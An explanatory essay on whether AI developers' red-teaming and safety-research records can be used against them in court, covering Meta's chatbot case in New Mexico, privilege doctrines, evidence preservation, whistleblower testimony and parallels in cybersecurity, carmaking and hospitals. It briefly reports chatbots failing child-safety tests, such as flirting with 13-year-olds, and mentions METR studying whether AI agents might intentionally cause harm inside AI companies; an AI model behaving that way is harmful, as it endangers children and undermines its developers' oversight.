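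Capital One argued that the ruling would push companies either to keep no security firm on retainer or to hire an unfamiliar one in the middle of a crisis. Trenga answered that companies could use different vendors, scopes of work or teams. Target had run two investigations after its breach, one for business purposes and one for its lawyers, and IAPP recommends that model for AI. Under it, a developer's engineers would run their usual tests while a separate team tested the product for the lawyers, for example to help them respond to a threatened lawsuit.

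The engineers' tests would still be open to discovery, and the developer couldn't easily use the lawyers' tests to make repairs. In the Experian breach case that Trenga quoted, the court reasoned that Experian would have given the full report to the team making repairs if that had been the report's main purpose. To fix a chatbot, engineers need the exact prompts that broke it, but the more of them who read the lawyers' report, the more it looks like an engineering document.

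Work-product protection also has limits. Under the federal rule, an opponent can obtain factual material by showing a substantial need for it and no practical way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Torrez's investigators could test Instagram with decoy accounts, but they had no way to test a chatbot that Meta never released, so Meta's own record may be the only evidence of how that chatbot behaved.

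### A privilege for self-criticism

Some lawyers have argued for a self-critical analysis privilege, which would fit safety testing much better. It began after Frank Bredice died at Doctors Hospital in Washington in December 1966. The hospital's staff held meetings to review patients' care, as its accreditation required. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1995), the representative of Bredice's estate sued for malpractice and asked for the minutes of any meeting about his treatment. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court protected the minutes because the public had a strong interest in hospitals examining their own care critically.

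The argument is that people write less frankly about their mistakes if they expect a plaintiff to read what they wrote. It resembles the reasoning behind the rule on later repairs, but it would protect the analysis as well as the repair. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* sets out what courts look for:

- The company was critically examining itself.
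- The public has a strong interest in the free flow of that kind of information.
- Discovery would curtail the flow.
- The company expected the document to stay confidential, and kept it so.

The law firm cites *Tice v. American Airlines* as a case in which the privilege succeeded. A red-teaming report could meet most of these conditions. It is much harder to say whether discovery would curtail red teaming. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the privilege for routine safety reviews largely because it doubted that discovery would curtail them.

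In December 1988, Kevin Dowling, first mate on a cruise ship in Hawaii, slipped on the deck and badly injured his back. He blamed oil leaking from a mooring fitting. He asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee, but the trial court let the company withhold all but a few excerpts about the leak, and the jury found for the company. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), Judge Hall ordered a new trial and required the company to produce the minutes.

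Hall thought that discovery would rarely stop companies from reviewing safety, since they want to avoid accidents, lawsuits and a bad reputation. She pointed out that carmakers still ran voluntary safety tests after an internal cost memo had exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. She wrote that it would be "perverse" to assume that fear of a hypothetical lawsuit would inhibit the reviews meant to prevent it. She also doubted that companies usually kept such reviews secret, and saw nothing unfair in disclosing an assessment a company had chosen to make. She argued that a privilege for product safety reviews would make it nearly impossible for plaintiffs to prove malice, and very hard to prove that a manufacturer had concealed a known danger.

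Her carmaker example shows that companies keep testing, but it is weak evidence of how candidly they write up the results. Her point about secrecy also fits AI badly. She couldn't see why anyone would gather information about hazards on a ship and then hide it, but an AI developer has a reason to hide a working jailbreak, because other people could use it. Her argument about concealment, however, applies directly to New Mexico's case against Meta.

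Hall left open the possibility of more protection for investigations after an accident, because she thought disclosure was more likely to discourage them. Red teaming before a launch would fall outside that protection. She also noted *FTC v. TRW* (1980), in which a federal appeals court held that the privilege did not apply against a government agency. Under that reasoning, even a court that accepted the privilege might refuse to apply it against Torrez.

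### New Mexico's closed list

A developer in a New Mexico state court probably couldn't claim a privilege for self-critical analysis. The federal rules let judges develop new privileges case by case, but New Mexico's Rule 11-501 allows only those that the constitution or the state Supreme Court's rules provide, and none of them covers such analysis.

The court has kept to that rule even when it had strong reasons not to. Seven-year-old Robbie Romero disappeared near his home in Santa Fe in 2000. His parents sued over the police investigation and asked for the criminal file. The city warned that disclosure could endanger informants, ruin a prosecution and put Robbie at risk if he was still alive. In *Estate of Romero v. City of Santa Fe*, Justice Chávez (2006) acknowledged the "great force" of these concerns but held that the court could not recognise a privilege outside the rules.

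He did allow trial judges to weigh the interest in confidentiality against the parents' need for the file, and to withhold some of it. State law already exempted some police records from public inspection, which showed that legislators considered their confidentiality important. A developer could make the same argument, but it would need a comparable policy in New Mexico law on AI safety tests, and none is apparent.

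Legislators can't create a privilege by statute alone either. *Ammerman v. Hubbard Broadcasting* (1976), included in the case notes to *N.M. R. Evid. 11-501*, struck down a statutory privilege for journalists' sources because only the New Mexico Supreme Court may make rules of evidence. Under Rule 11-502, however, if a law requires a report and provides for its confidentiality, whoever makes the report may refuse to disclose it. A law that required red-teaming reports and kept them confidential might therefore protect them from disclosure. The protection would not apply if a report broke the law requiring it, or if the case concerned fraud in the report.

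Federal courts in New Mexico apply federal privilege law to federal claims, but that law is unlikely to give a developer much protection. In *Tanner v. McMurray*, Browning (2019) found no viable self-critical analysis privilege for a jail health contractor's quality-improvement records.

### Limits on who sees the records

A developer that has to hand over its tests can ask for a protective order, which limits who may see documents from discovery and what they may do with them. Capital One's customers got the Mandiant report under a protective order. Such an order can stop a plaintiff from giving the documents to a newspaper or a competitor, but it usually doesn't stop the plaintiff from using them to prove the case.

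Sealing restricts public access to material filed with the court, and judges usually want a stronger reason for it because the public has an interest in seeing what a decision rests on. In her 2026 order in the federal litigation *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction/Personal Injury Products Liability Litigation*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers required "compelling reasons" to seal material at summary judgment. A developer might meet that standard for jailbreaks that still work, since publishing them would help people misuse the product, but it would have a harder time doing so for an embarrassing failure rate.

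The public never got the red-teaming exhibit in Santa Fe, but McCoy read its results aloud on a broadcast that reporters were watching. A judge can close a courtroom for part of a trial, but the jurors still hear the evidence.

### The duty to keep what exists

Deleting the tests is the riskiest option. Once a company reasonably expects litigation, which can be well before anyone sues, it must preserve relevant records and suspend any automatic deletion that would destroy them. For a red team, that could mean keeping the prompts, the responses, the grades and the version of the model tested, because a percentage score is hard to check without them.

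In federal court, Rule 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic records that a party should have kept and cannot replace. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may tell jurors to presume that it was unfavourable, or decide the case against that party. New Mexico's courts can also punish the destruction of evidence. Deleting a child-safety test could hurt a developer in Meta's position more than disclosing it, because jurors who heard about the deletion might assume a failure rate well above 66.8%.

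A company that expects a lawsuit must keep its existing test results, but preservation rules alone don't require it to run more tests or create any other new record.

### When lawyers tell researchers to change their findings

Privilege does not protect legal advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. In October 2025, a judge in Washington applied this exception to advice from Meta's lawyers about research on teenagers.

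In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a consumer protection suit in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, Meta handed over four internal documents, then demanded them back as privileged. They dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing the federal litigation in California. Judge Yvonne Williams described their contents. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove findings that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth recounted legal advice on a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

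Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, but she did not decide whether it had done so. She relied on a broad version of the exception, which covers crime and fraud as well as misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

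Two California courts examined the same documents in January 2026 and disagreed with her. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court held that advice on how to direct, describe and publish research stays privileged unless someone destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

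The business groups argued that "obfuscating" liability, as Williams used the term, could cover nearly any advice on reducing legal risk. They have a point, because lawyers routinely tell employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion, and that can make a plaintiff's case harder to prove. But advice to remove a finding because investigators might use it goes well beyond careful wording. The California courts' test is clearer because it depends on whether the evidence is preserved and turned over to the other side.

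The District of Columbia Court of Appeals left Williams's order in place in July 2026 but didn't fully endorse her reasoning. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports that Meta could have won only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that the company had used legal advice to further a fraud.

New Mexico's exception covers legal services that someone sought in order to commit what they knew, or should have known, was "a crime or fraud". It doesn't mention other misconduct, so Meta might have had a better chance in Santa Fe of keeping the four documents private. But the state could have argued that advice to hide a product's dangers from families furthered a fraud.

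None of these rulings made the research itself privileged. In May 2026, the federal magistrate judge in California ordered Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck but let it withhold the exchanges in which its lawyers had urged changes, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). A plaintiff could likewise seek the drafts of a red-teaming report and compare them to see whether the developer had removed a failure rate.

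That comparison is possible only if somebody ran the test. Under the California state court's approach, a lawyer's confidential advice to a developer not to study a risk stays privileged as long as the developer doesn't destroy or conceal evidence it already has.

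## Why might such evidence discourage safety testing, or encourage it?

Some lawyers and journalists worry that using internal test records as evidence will lead developers to look for fewer faults, because a court cannot order a developer to hand over the results of a study it never did. Meta's report gave New Mexico a dated record of what people at the company knew about one chatbot product. A competitor that had run no such test would have had nothing comparable to hand over, even if its chatbot was worse. Others reply that the law often punishes ignorance too, and that a fault usually does more damage if nobody finds it in time.

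### The argument that it discourages testing

Before the trial, lawyers writing for IAPP, an association for people who work on privacy, wrote that AI red teaming leaves "a considerable paper trail" when testers do it correctly. The trail includes the testers' messages, the steps they took, the fixes they tried and what they concluded. Engineers need these records to repair the system, but someone suing the company can use them to show that it knew about a flaw. The records are especially damaging if the company can't show that it responded appropriately. Companies therefore have a "countervailing disincentive" to create them.

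The verdicts against Meta brought a similar argument to a wider audience. Five days after the Santa Fe jury's decision, Vanian (2026) wrote in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that Facebook had hired social scientists more than a decade earlier, partly to show that it took the risks of its products seriously. Lawyers in New Mexico and Los Angeles then used such research against the company. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic, which had also invested heavily in studying their effects on users, now had to ask whether to keep funding that work or suppress it. Eberly warned technology executives in *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* that the same pressure could limit what companies document and share.

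Vanian was writing about studies of users, which expose a company to more legal risk than red teaming does. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that jurors saw surveys in which a significant proportion of teenage Instagram users said they had received unwanted sexual advances. Such surveys are evidence that real teenagers had bad experiences, whereas a red-team result shows only what a product did when testers provoked it, so if fear of lawsuits discourages safety work, it should discourage user surveys most.

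The argument also assumes that a developer with few records is harder to sue. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) give some support for this in *Catastrophic Liability*, although they want developers to document more. They complain that many AI labs disclose so little about their safety measures and testing that outsiders struggle to verify safety claims or establish liability. Discovery can reach unpublished records, but only if someone made them.

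### Four ways to cut back

A developer worried that its test records could be used against it in court has at least four options, which differ greatly in how much they endanger users. People who worry that such evidence discourages testing often discuss only one of them, which is to stop testing.

It could test less. This is the worst option for users, because engineers can't repair a fault that nobody has found.

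A company could run the same tests but write less down. A tester might tell the engineers in a meeting that the chatbot flirts with 13-year-olds, and they might fix it that afternoon. But when the company changes the underlying model a year later, nobody has the prompts to check whether the fault has come back. Keeping fewer records also wouldn't fully protect the company, since a plaintiff can still question the tester under oath.

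A company could route the tests through lawyers in the hope of keeping them privileged. The testing would still happen, but fewer people would learn from it. IAPP advises companies to share privileged results only with employees who need them, and says the safest course is to disclose little or nothing to regulators or the public. Even publishing a summary might waive privilege over the underlying findings.

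A company could also narrow what it tests, leaving out the questions most likely to produce damaging answers. For example, it could run thousands of tests on whether its chatbot helps people make weapons and none on how it responds to a lonely teenager. This option is the hardest to detect from outside, because the company can truthfully say that it tests more than ever.

### Why not testing is also risky

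A developer can be negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, without knowing about the fault that hurt someone. In a negligence case, a court would examine, among other things, whether the developer had been careful enough in testing, as Lawfare explains. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. In their hypothetical example, a company releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people could misuse it, and somebody uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The company could plausibly be liable.

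Testing can also protect a developer from liability. An essay in Noema argues that under current law, a developer that runs all the standard red teaming and evaluations is unlikely to be liable if someone then jailbreaks its model. But the essay presents this as a reason for stricter liability, because a developer that only has to match its competitors has little legal reason to invent harder tests. If they all quietly cut back, the standard they are held to drops too.

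New Mexico's case relied on consumer protection law rather than negligence. Ignorance is a poor defence there too, because the Unfair Practices Act defines knowledge broadly. But to show that a company stayed ignorant on purpose, the state would need evidence such as an email telling staff not to run a test. A company that never considered testing would leave no such email, and might more easily avoid civil penalties, which require wilfulness.

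Few large companies could stay ignorant of a chatbot's risks just by not testing it. At Meta, Ravi Sinha and Antigone Davis objected to romantic chatbots in January 2024 without citing a failure rate. New Mexico would still have had their messages if Meta had never run the June 2025 tests.

A developer that doesn't test also gives up evidence it could use in its defense, as Meta could use its cancelled launch. Test results are most damaging when a company proceeds despite them. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* reports that Béjar, testifying in a separate federal trial in Oakland, said he had seen several internal studies of risks to teenagers. He complained that Meta almost always chose growth and revenue over safety. Meta denied this and said it had tried to address the risks.

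Companies may also have to test for reasons unrelated to any particular lawsuit. Joey Melo, a red-team specialist at the security firm CrowdStrike, told TechTarget that he expected regulators and insurers to increasingly require such testing.

### An illustration in numbers

Whether testing is financially worthwhile for a developer depends on how much it reduces the chance of a lawsuit and how much the test records add to the cost of losing one. The numbers in the following example are invented and are not estimates for Meta or any other company.

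Suppose a new chatbot has a 30% chance of a serious fault. If the developer releases it untested, a fault brings a 20% chance of a lawsuit that costs $100 million. Testing costs $0.5 million and always finds any fault, and fixing it costs $2 million. But if a lawsuit comes anyway, the test record triples the loss to $300 million.

| What happens | Calculation ($ million) | Expected cost ($ million) |
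|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 | 6.0 |
| Test and fix, chance of a suit falls to 5% | 0.5 + 0.3 × (2 + 0.05 × 300) | 5.6 |
| Test and fix, chance of a suit falls to 10% | 0.5 + 0.3 × (2 + 0.10 × 300) | 10.1 |
| Test but no fix | 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 300 | 18.5 |
| No test, and courts double the loss for not testing | 0.3 × 0.2 × 200 | 12.0 |

Testing is barely worthwhile financially if the fix cuts the chance of a lawsuit to 5%. At 10%, it is worthwhile only if courts double the loss for developers that didn't test. The break-even chance of a lawsuit is about 5.4% without that penalty and about 12.1% with it. So a court that wants developers to test has to penalize them for not testing, as well as consider the tests that exist.

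A developer fares worst by far if it tests, finds a fault and does nothing. Once the fault is on record, leaving it alone risks $300 million rather than $100 million, so the developer has a strong reason to fix it. But the prospect of creating such a record also makes testing less attractive in the first place.

The example also suggests that developers have a stronger reason to keep fewer records than to do less testing. Suppose the developer tests and fixes the chatbot without keeping any record, so a lawsuit still costs $100 million. If the chance of a lawsuit falls to 10%, the expected cost is $4.1 million. Without notes, engineers might repair the fault less thoroughly, so that the chance falls only to 15%. The expected cost would then be $5.6 million, which is still lower than if the developer hadn't tested. In practice the developer would save less, because employees can still testify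 about what they found.

Several of the assumptions could change the result:

- **How likely a fault is.** Even if the fix cuts the chance of a lawsuit to 5%, testing pays only when the chance of a fault is above about 17%. If the fix cuts it only to 10%, testing doesn't pay however likely the fault is.
- **How much the record matters.** If it raised the loss by half instead of tripling it, a fix that cut the chance of a lawsuit to 10% would bring the expected cost back to $5.6 million. The New Mexico verdict gives no way to estimate this effect.
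- **How long the lawsuit takes.** The developer pays for testing now, but might pay for a lawsuit ten years later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, not testing would cost about $2.3 million in today's money, while testing with the better fix would cost about $2.8 million.

Long delays before a penalty are realistic. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, notes that many details of the Cambridge Analytica scandal came out nearly ten years before the $25 billion penalty for it. The other $17 billion of the $42 billion is a settlement with states in August 2026 over Meta's effects on teenagers' mental health. A $0.5 million test looks cheap next to these sums, but a developer could also see them as a reason not to create damaging records. Olson expects records of AI companies' warnings, tests and product decisions to shape future verdicts.

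The developer could also cancel the product, as Meta says it did. If cancelling prevented any lawsuit, testing would be better for the developer than not testing as long as the lost profit was below about $18.3 million. But Meta's report ended up in a lawsuit about its other products, so a test record can still be used against a developer that cancels a launch.

These sums include only what the developer pays. A fix that halves the chance of a lawsuit may also halve the number of children who get hurt, yet in the 10% case the developer would save $4.1 million by not testing. Van der Merwe and colleagues give other reasons why the threat of lawsuits is too weak on its own: victims may never learn that an AI system was involved, and a company can't pay damages beyond its resources. They think regulation would govern the most advanced AI systems better, with lawsuits in a supporting role.

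### What former Meta researchers told the Senate

There is some evidence that legal worries changed what Meta studied, but it concerns research on users, and Meta disputes the most serious parts.

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg asked his senior managers that September whether the company should stop researching harm to users' mental health. He pointed to Apple as a company that didn't seem to do such research, according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*. Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research* says that Meta discussed centralising access to sensitive studies, outsourcing them or disbanding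 some teams, and favoured centralising. The emails, which became public through New Mexico's lawsuit, are strong evidence of what Meta considered, but they don't show that it stopped the research.

Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, say that lawyers then took control of sensitive work. Both had studied the safety of Meta's virtual reality (VR) headsets, and they appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 9 September 2025. They were among six current and former employees who had given Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. New Mexico also wanted Sattizahn's testimony.

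Sattizahn (2025) wrote in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* that 44% of VR users in one of his surveys reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to physical sexual advances. He also found that harm caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. He alleged that Meta then removed questions about emotional and psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. If true, this is a clear example of narrowing a study to avoid creating evidence.

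He also alleged that Meta told researchers to destroy evidence. He said his team learned during research in Germany that underage children had received demands for sex acts and nude photos in VR, and that the company demanded the team erase its findings. Sattizahn (2025) later told senators, in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, that lawyers had blocked entire studies and, with rare exceptions, edited the results in every report he published at Meta after Haugen's disclosures.

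Cayce Savage led research on young people's safety in VR. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she says Meta would not let her find out what percentage of children were being harmed. She turned instead to public app reviews, which described children meeting adults who wanted to exploit them. Reviews can show that a problem exists but not what percentage of children are harmed.

A Meta spokesperson told Fox News that the allegations were "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents. The company said it had never imposed a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies related to its VR division since the start of 2022, on subjects including youth safety and well-being.

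That number would be good evidence against a claim that Meta had stopped studying safety, but neither witness made that claim. Sattizahn replied that he and the other whistleblowers had conducted many of the studies themselves, under the restrictions they were complaining about. Savage added that Meta could approve a study and never carry it out. Her example was Project Horton, which would have examined better ways to establish users' ages. Meta said that its research leaders dropped the project because the company was already developing parental controls and asking users for their birthdates. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) replied that Meta had released the parental tools before it approved the project, so they couldn't explain why it was later dropped.

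Meta also denied that lawyers approved studies or edited results. It said the lawyers gave advice while research leaders made the decisions. On the German interviews, it said privacy laws required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. Savage and Sattizahn answered that the team had interviewed the child's mother, with her consent, and gathered no personally identifiable information about the child.

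A Senate hearing doesn't decide who is right. The closest thing to a judicial finding is the District of Columbia judge's ruling of probable cause, and two California courts later departed from it. But both sides agree that lawyers advised Meta's researchers on sensitive work and that the company changed its rules after Haugen's disclosures. Meta explained internally that it had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of conducting and sharing sensitive research. Meta said the aim was to make research accurate and useful for product decisions, while Savage said lawyers told her it was to "mitigate risk" to the company.

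Even if the witnesses are right, fear of lawsuits was only one possible motive. Savage said managers told her that the new rules would protect researchers if someone leaked their work, and a privilege in court would do little to prevent leaks. She also thought Meta avoided counting underage children because it would have had to remove them and report fewer users to shareholders. Plaintiffs in other litigation have alleged that Meta blocked tests of safety features that might have slowed its growth, according to Carrier Management (2025). They also accused Meta of suppressing a study that found evidence of harm from social media. Andy Stone replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

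### What AI developers have done

Meta kept testing its chatbots after New Mexico sued. The lawsuit was eighteen months old when the company produced the June 2025 red-teaming report. Two months later, Meta finished the round of more than 45,000 prompts on rivals' chatbots. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* reports that workers logged the replies in spreadsheets and also tested how the chatbots handled images of pills, knives and nooses. Records of competitors' failures are less dangerous to Meta than records of its own, but a company very afraid of legal discovery would probably not have created either.

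A Meta spokesperson defended the tests of rivals as "responsible, industry-standard practice". That statement could make it harder for Meta to argue in a future negligence case that it was reasonable to release a chatbot for teenagers without similar tests.

Both exercises took place before the November 2025 discovery order, when Meta could still hope to keep its chatbot records from the state. Evidence from after the trial would be more informative, but there is less of it. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) reported three days after the Santa Fe verdict that companies were refocusing on children's safety, especially age verification. That was too early to know how far they would follow through. A company can also improve its age checks without testing how its chatbot talks to children.

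In 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve what non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but they had no editorial control. Developers determined to avoid written criticism would probably not have agreed to this. However, METR was studying whether AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. Those findings would be much less useful to a family suing over a child's conversations with a chatbot, so a developer could welcome METR's tests while avoiding others.

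It is unclear whether developers' published safety reports grew or shrank during 2026, and the answer would be hard to interpret. A developer might publish less because its lawyers worry about waiving privilege, even though its engineers test as much as before. Or it might publish longer reports that omit the subjects most likely to interest a jury. It would be more useful to check whether developers kept reporting results on the same child-safety risks from one model to the next.

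The researcher Kate Blocker told reporters that AI companies studied how their models behaved, but that there was "a significant gap" in research on how chatbots affect children's development, according to TechDefused. That gap existed before the verdicts, but they may give companies another reason not to fill it.

Some people at Meta would prefer to keep doing research but not publish it. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior data analyst told a Tennessee jury that outsiders would misinterpret and misrepresent Meta's user research, as he thought they had after a famous leak. Keeping research internal makes it less likely to reach the press, but doesn't protect it from discovery in a lawsuit.

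## What happened in other industries when safety records became evidence?

AI developers have had only a few years to react to the risk that a jury will read their test results, while some other industries have had decades. In those industries, lawsuits seem to have changed what companies wrote down and who could read it more than they discouraged companies from looking for faults. Laws that keep safety records out of court have not clearly improved safety.

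### What lawyers told breach investigators

The most detailed evidence comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews, held between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with data breaches. The researchers took notes instead of recording, because recording made people uncomfortable, and later asked the participants to check a summary of the findings. Interviews are a good way to learn what lawyers ask for and why, but the researchers acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or prove what causes it.

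None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report on a breach, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in under 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups" in it. Several lawyers blamed the Capital One ruling. One of them recalled getting written reports about 75% of the time before the ruling and at most 25% of the time afterwards.

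When investigators did write a report, lawyers edited it. One lawyer's guidelines included "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered two or three days of argument with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a particular server vulnerable.

Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If a report proposes nine repairs and the client makes three, a plaintiff in a later case can ask about the other six. Many lawyers thought it was enough to give the advice orally. The investigators mostly disagreed. Spoken advice is lost when the staff who heard it leave, and a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block is too long to pass on orally. IT departments also find it harder to get money for a repair without a written recommendation.

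Lawyers were more willing to ask for a written report when the client's security had been good, so the companies that had the most to learn were likely to have the thinnest records.

Fear of disclosure and the hope of winning legal privilege both distorted security investigations. To make an investigation look like legal advice, lawyers hired security firms that didn't know the client's network, limited the firms' contact with the client's staff and cut general security advice. A developer that sends its red teaming through lawyers could expect similar problems.

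Red teaming is more like the tests companies run before a breach than the investigations they run afterward. In a penetration test, for example, hired hackers attack a client's systems. Courts seldom protect the results of such tests from disclosure. Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer, claimed privilege over technology audits from the two years before its 2015 breach, but a federal court rejected the claim even though the company had put its lawyers in charge of the audits.

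Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed nonetheless thought the risk that such exposure would deter testing was more theoretical than real, because preventing a breach was worth much more to a company than avoiding a damaging document. Some lawyers were less sure and worried that it deterred certain clients from testing.

Lawyers changed how these tests were written up. One removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language". Another told a security firm never to finalize a terrible assessment, and a third said that particularly negative reports never reached the client. Withholding reports from the client may be almost as harmful as not testing. The milder edits are easier to defend. Some lawyers believed that security firms exaggerated risks to sell more services. If they were right, a calmer report may have been more accurate.

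Lawyers also routinely refused to give insurers and regulators anything in writing about a breach, because sharing it might waive privilege. That made it harder for insurers to learn which safeguards work and for regulators to investigate.

### The words General Motors avoided

In January 2008, General Motors (GM) held a training session for engineers who worked on the interiors of its cars. Twelve of the session's slides were about how to write documents. One listed words to avoid, including "Hindenburg", "rolling sarcophagus", "safety", "problem" and "defect". Another suggested writing "issue, condition, matter" instead of "problem", and saying that a part "does not perform to design" instead of calling it defective.

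The slides are attached to the *Consent Order* (2014) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States. They leave little doubt that GM was thinking about lawsuits and the press. GM told engineers to imagine their words in a major newspaper, and warned that somebody could take those words out of context.

In one example, lawyers at a trial used a 1999 memo by a DaimlerChrysler manager. He was weighing up a survey that NHTSA wanted on why some vehicles slipped from park into reverse. One "significant risk", he wrote, was that the survey could lend "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". A GM slide presented the memo as a lesson in careful writing. The memo is also rare written evidence of a manager counting legal exposure as a reason not to investigate a danger, although the slide doesn't show whether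 the survey went ahead.

Some of GM's advice was sensible. It is more useful to know that a flame "grew to 100mm in 15 sec" than that a part failed. GM had also reviewed ten weeks of safety comments by employees who drove company vehicles, and judged that 34% contained inappropriate language. A comment that the wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes helps an engineer more than "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen." But the slides also classed "Dangerous... almost caused accident" as unhelpful, even though a comment like that helps an investigator decide which complaint to read first.

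The guidance became public because of a different fault. In February 2014, GM began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position during driving. The engine then lost power, and in some crashes the airbags didn't inflate. The recall grew to about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States, and Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) puts the toll at 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

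NHTSA investigated why GM had taken so long to report the fault. In May 2014 GM admitted breaking the rule requiring notice within five working days, and agreed to pay $35 million, the legal maximum. The government released the training slides the same day, according to Fox Business' *GM to engineers*. In its announcement, NHTSA (2014) complained that GM had discouraged words that engineers needed.

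It is less clear whether the vocabulary delayed the recall. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* reports that Anton Valukas, the lawyer who led GM's internal investigation, described the same guidance. Staff had failed to connect the weak switch with the airbags that didn't inflate. Engineers who avoid the word "defect" may be slower to recognise one, but nobody has measured that effect. The recall also covered cars as old as the 2003 model year, five years before this session.

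The same slides show that GM was testing more. It had found that the headliners (ceiling linings) in some cars might not cushion a passenger's head well enough to meet a federal standard. For parts that it tested only once, GM lowered its maximum passing score on a head injury scale from 867 to 680, where lower is safer. It also began testing impacts from a range of angles instead of choosing one. So in one training session, GM told its engineers to test harder because of the federal standard and to write less frankly because it feared lawsuits and headlines.

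NHTSA then tried to reverse the guidance on writing. Under the consent order, GM's training had to "expressly disavow" statements "diluting the safety message". GM also had to keep a channel for employees to report safety concerns, enforce its ban on retaliation, and stop delaying recall decisions just because it hadn't found the exact cause or a remedy. These duties have no end date. For one year, GM also had to meet NHTSA every month and hand over a list of every safety issue its investigators were considering in cars already on the road.

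The order let NHTSA ask about each issue while GM was still investigating it, so the agency no longer had to rely only on the engineers' choice of words. GM completed the order's three-year term in 2017, but that doesn't show whether its engineers now write more openly.

### Hospitals and the promise of confidentiality

Medicine has tried hardest to encourage safety work by keeping records out of court. In peer review, a hospital's doctors examine a colleague's care or conduct and may restrict the colleague's practice. *Hospital Quality Improvement* (Benson, Benson and Stein, 2016) found that the District of Columbia and every state except New Jersey had some form of peer review privilege. Patients who sue for malpractice usually can't obtain what the reviewers wrote.

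If the privilege works as intended, hospitals in states with stronger protection should take more action against incompetent doctors. Scheutzow (1999) tested this in *State Medical Peer Review* by grading each state's laws and comparing the grades with the 3,328 disciplinary actions that hospitals reported to a national database over five years. According to Benson and colleagues, who want to abolish the protections, only a strong penalty for failing to report affected the amount of reporting.

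This is one of the few statistical tests of a safety privilege in any field, but it has two important weaknesses. Hospitals had to report only serious restrictions lasting more than 30 days, and over 80% of those in the data were permanent or indefinite. A hospital that spotted a struggling surgeon early and arranged more training would have had nothing to report. Scheutzow acknowledged this might be the best kind of peer review, but assumed more review would lead to more reports. Also, only three states appear to have had strong penalties. Two of them, New Jersey and West Virginia, offered no effective privilege, which makes it harder to separate the effect of penalties from that of privilege.

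Congress promised broader protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send reports of mistakes and near misses to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses them and suggests improvements. Courts generally can't order anyone to hand over this material. The patient's medical record and other original records aren't protected, so in principle an injured patient can still get the basic facts, though not the hospital's analysis.

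A 2019 review by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that over half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those hospitals, 80% believed the organisation's feedback had helped to prevent further harm, which is encouraging, although it is only the hospitals' own opinion.

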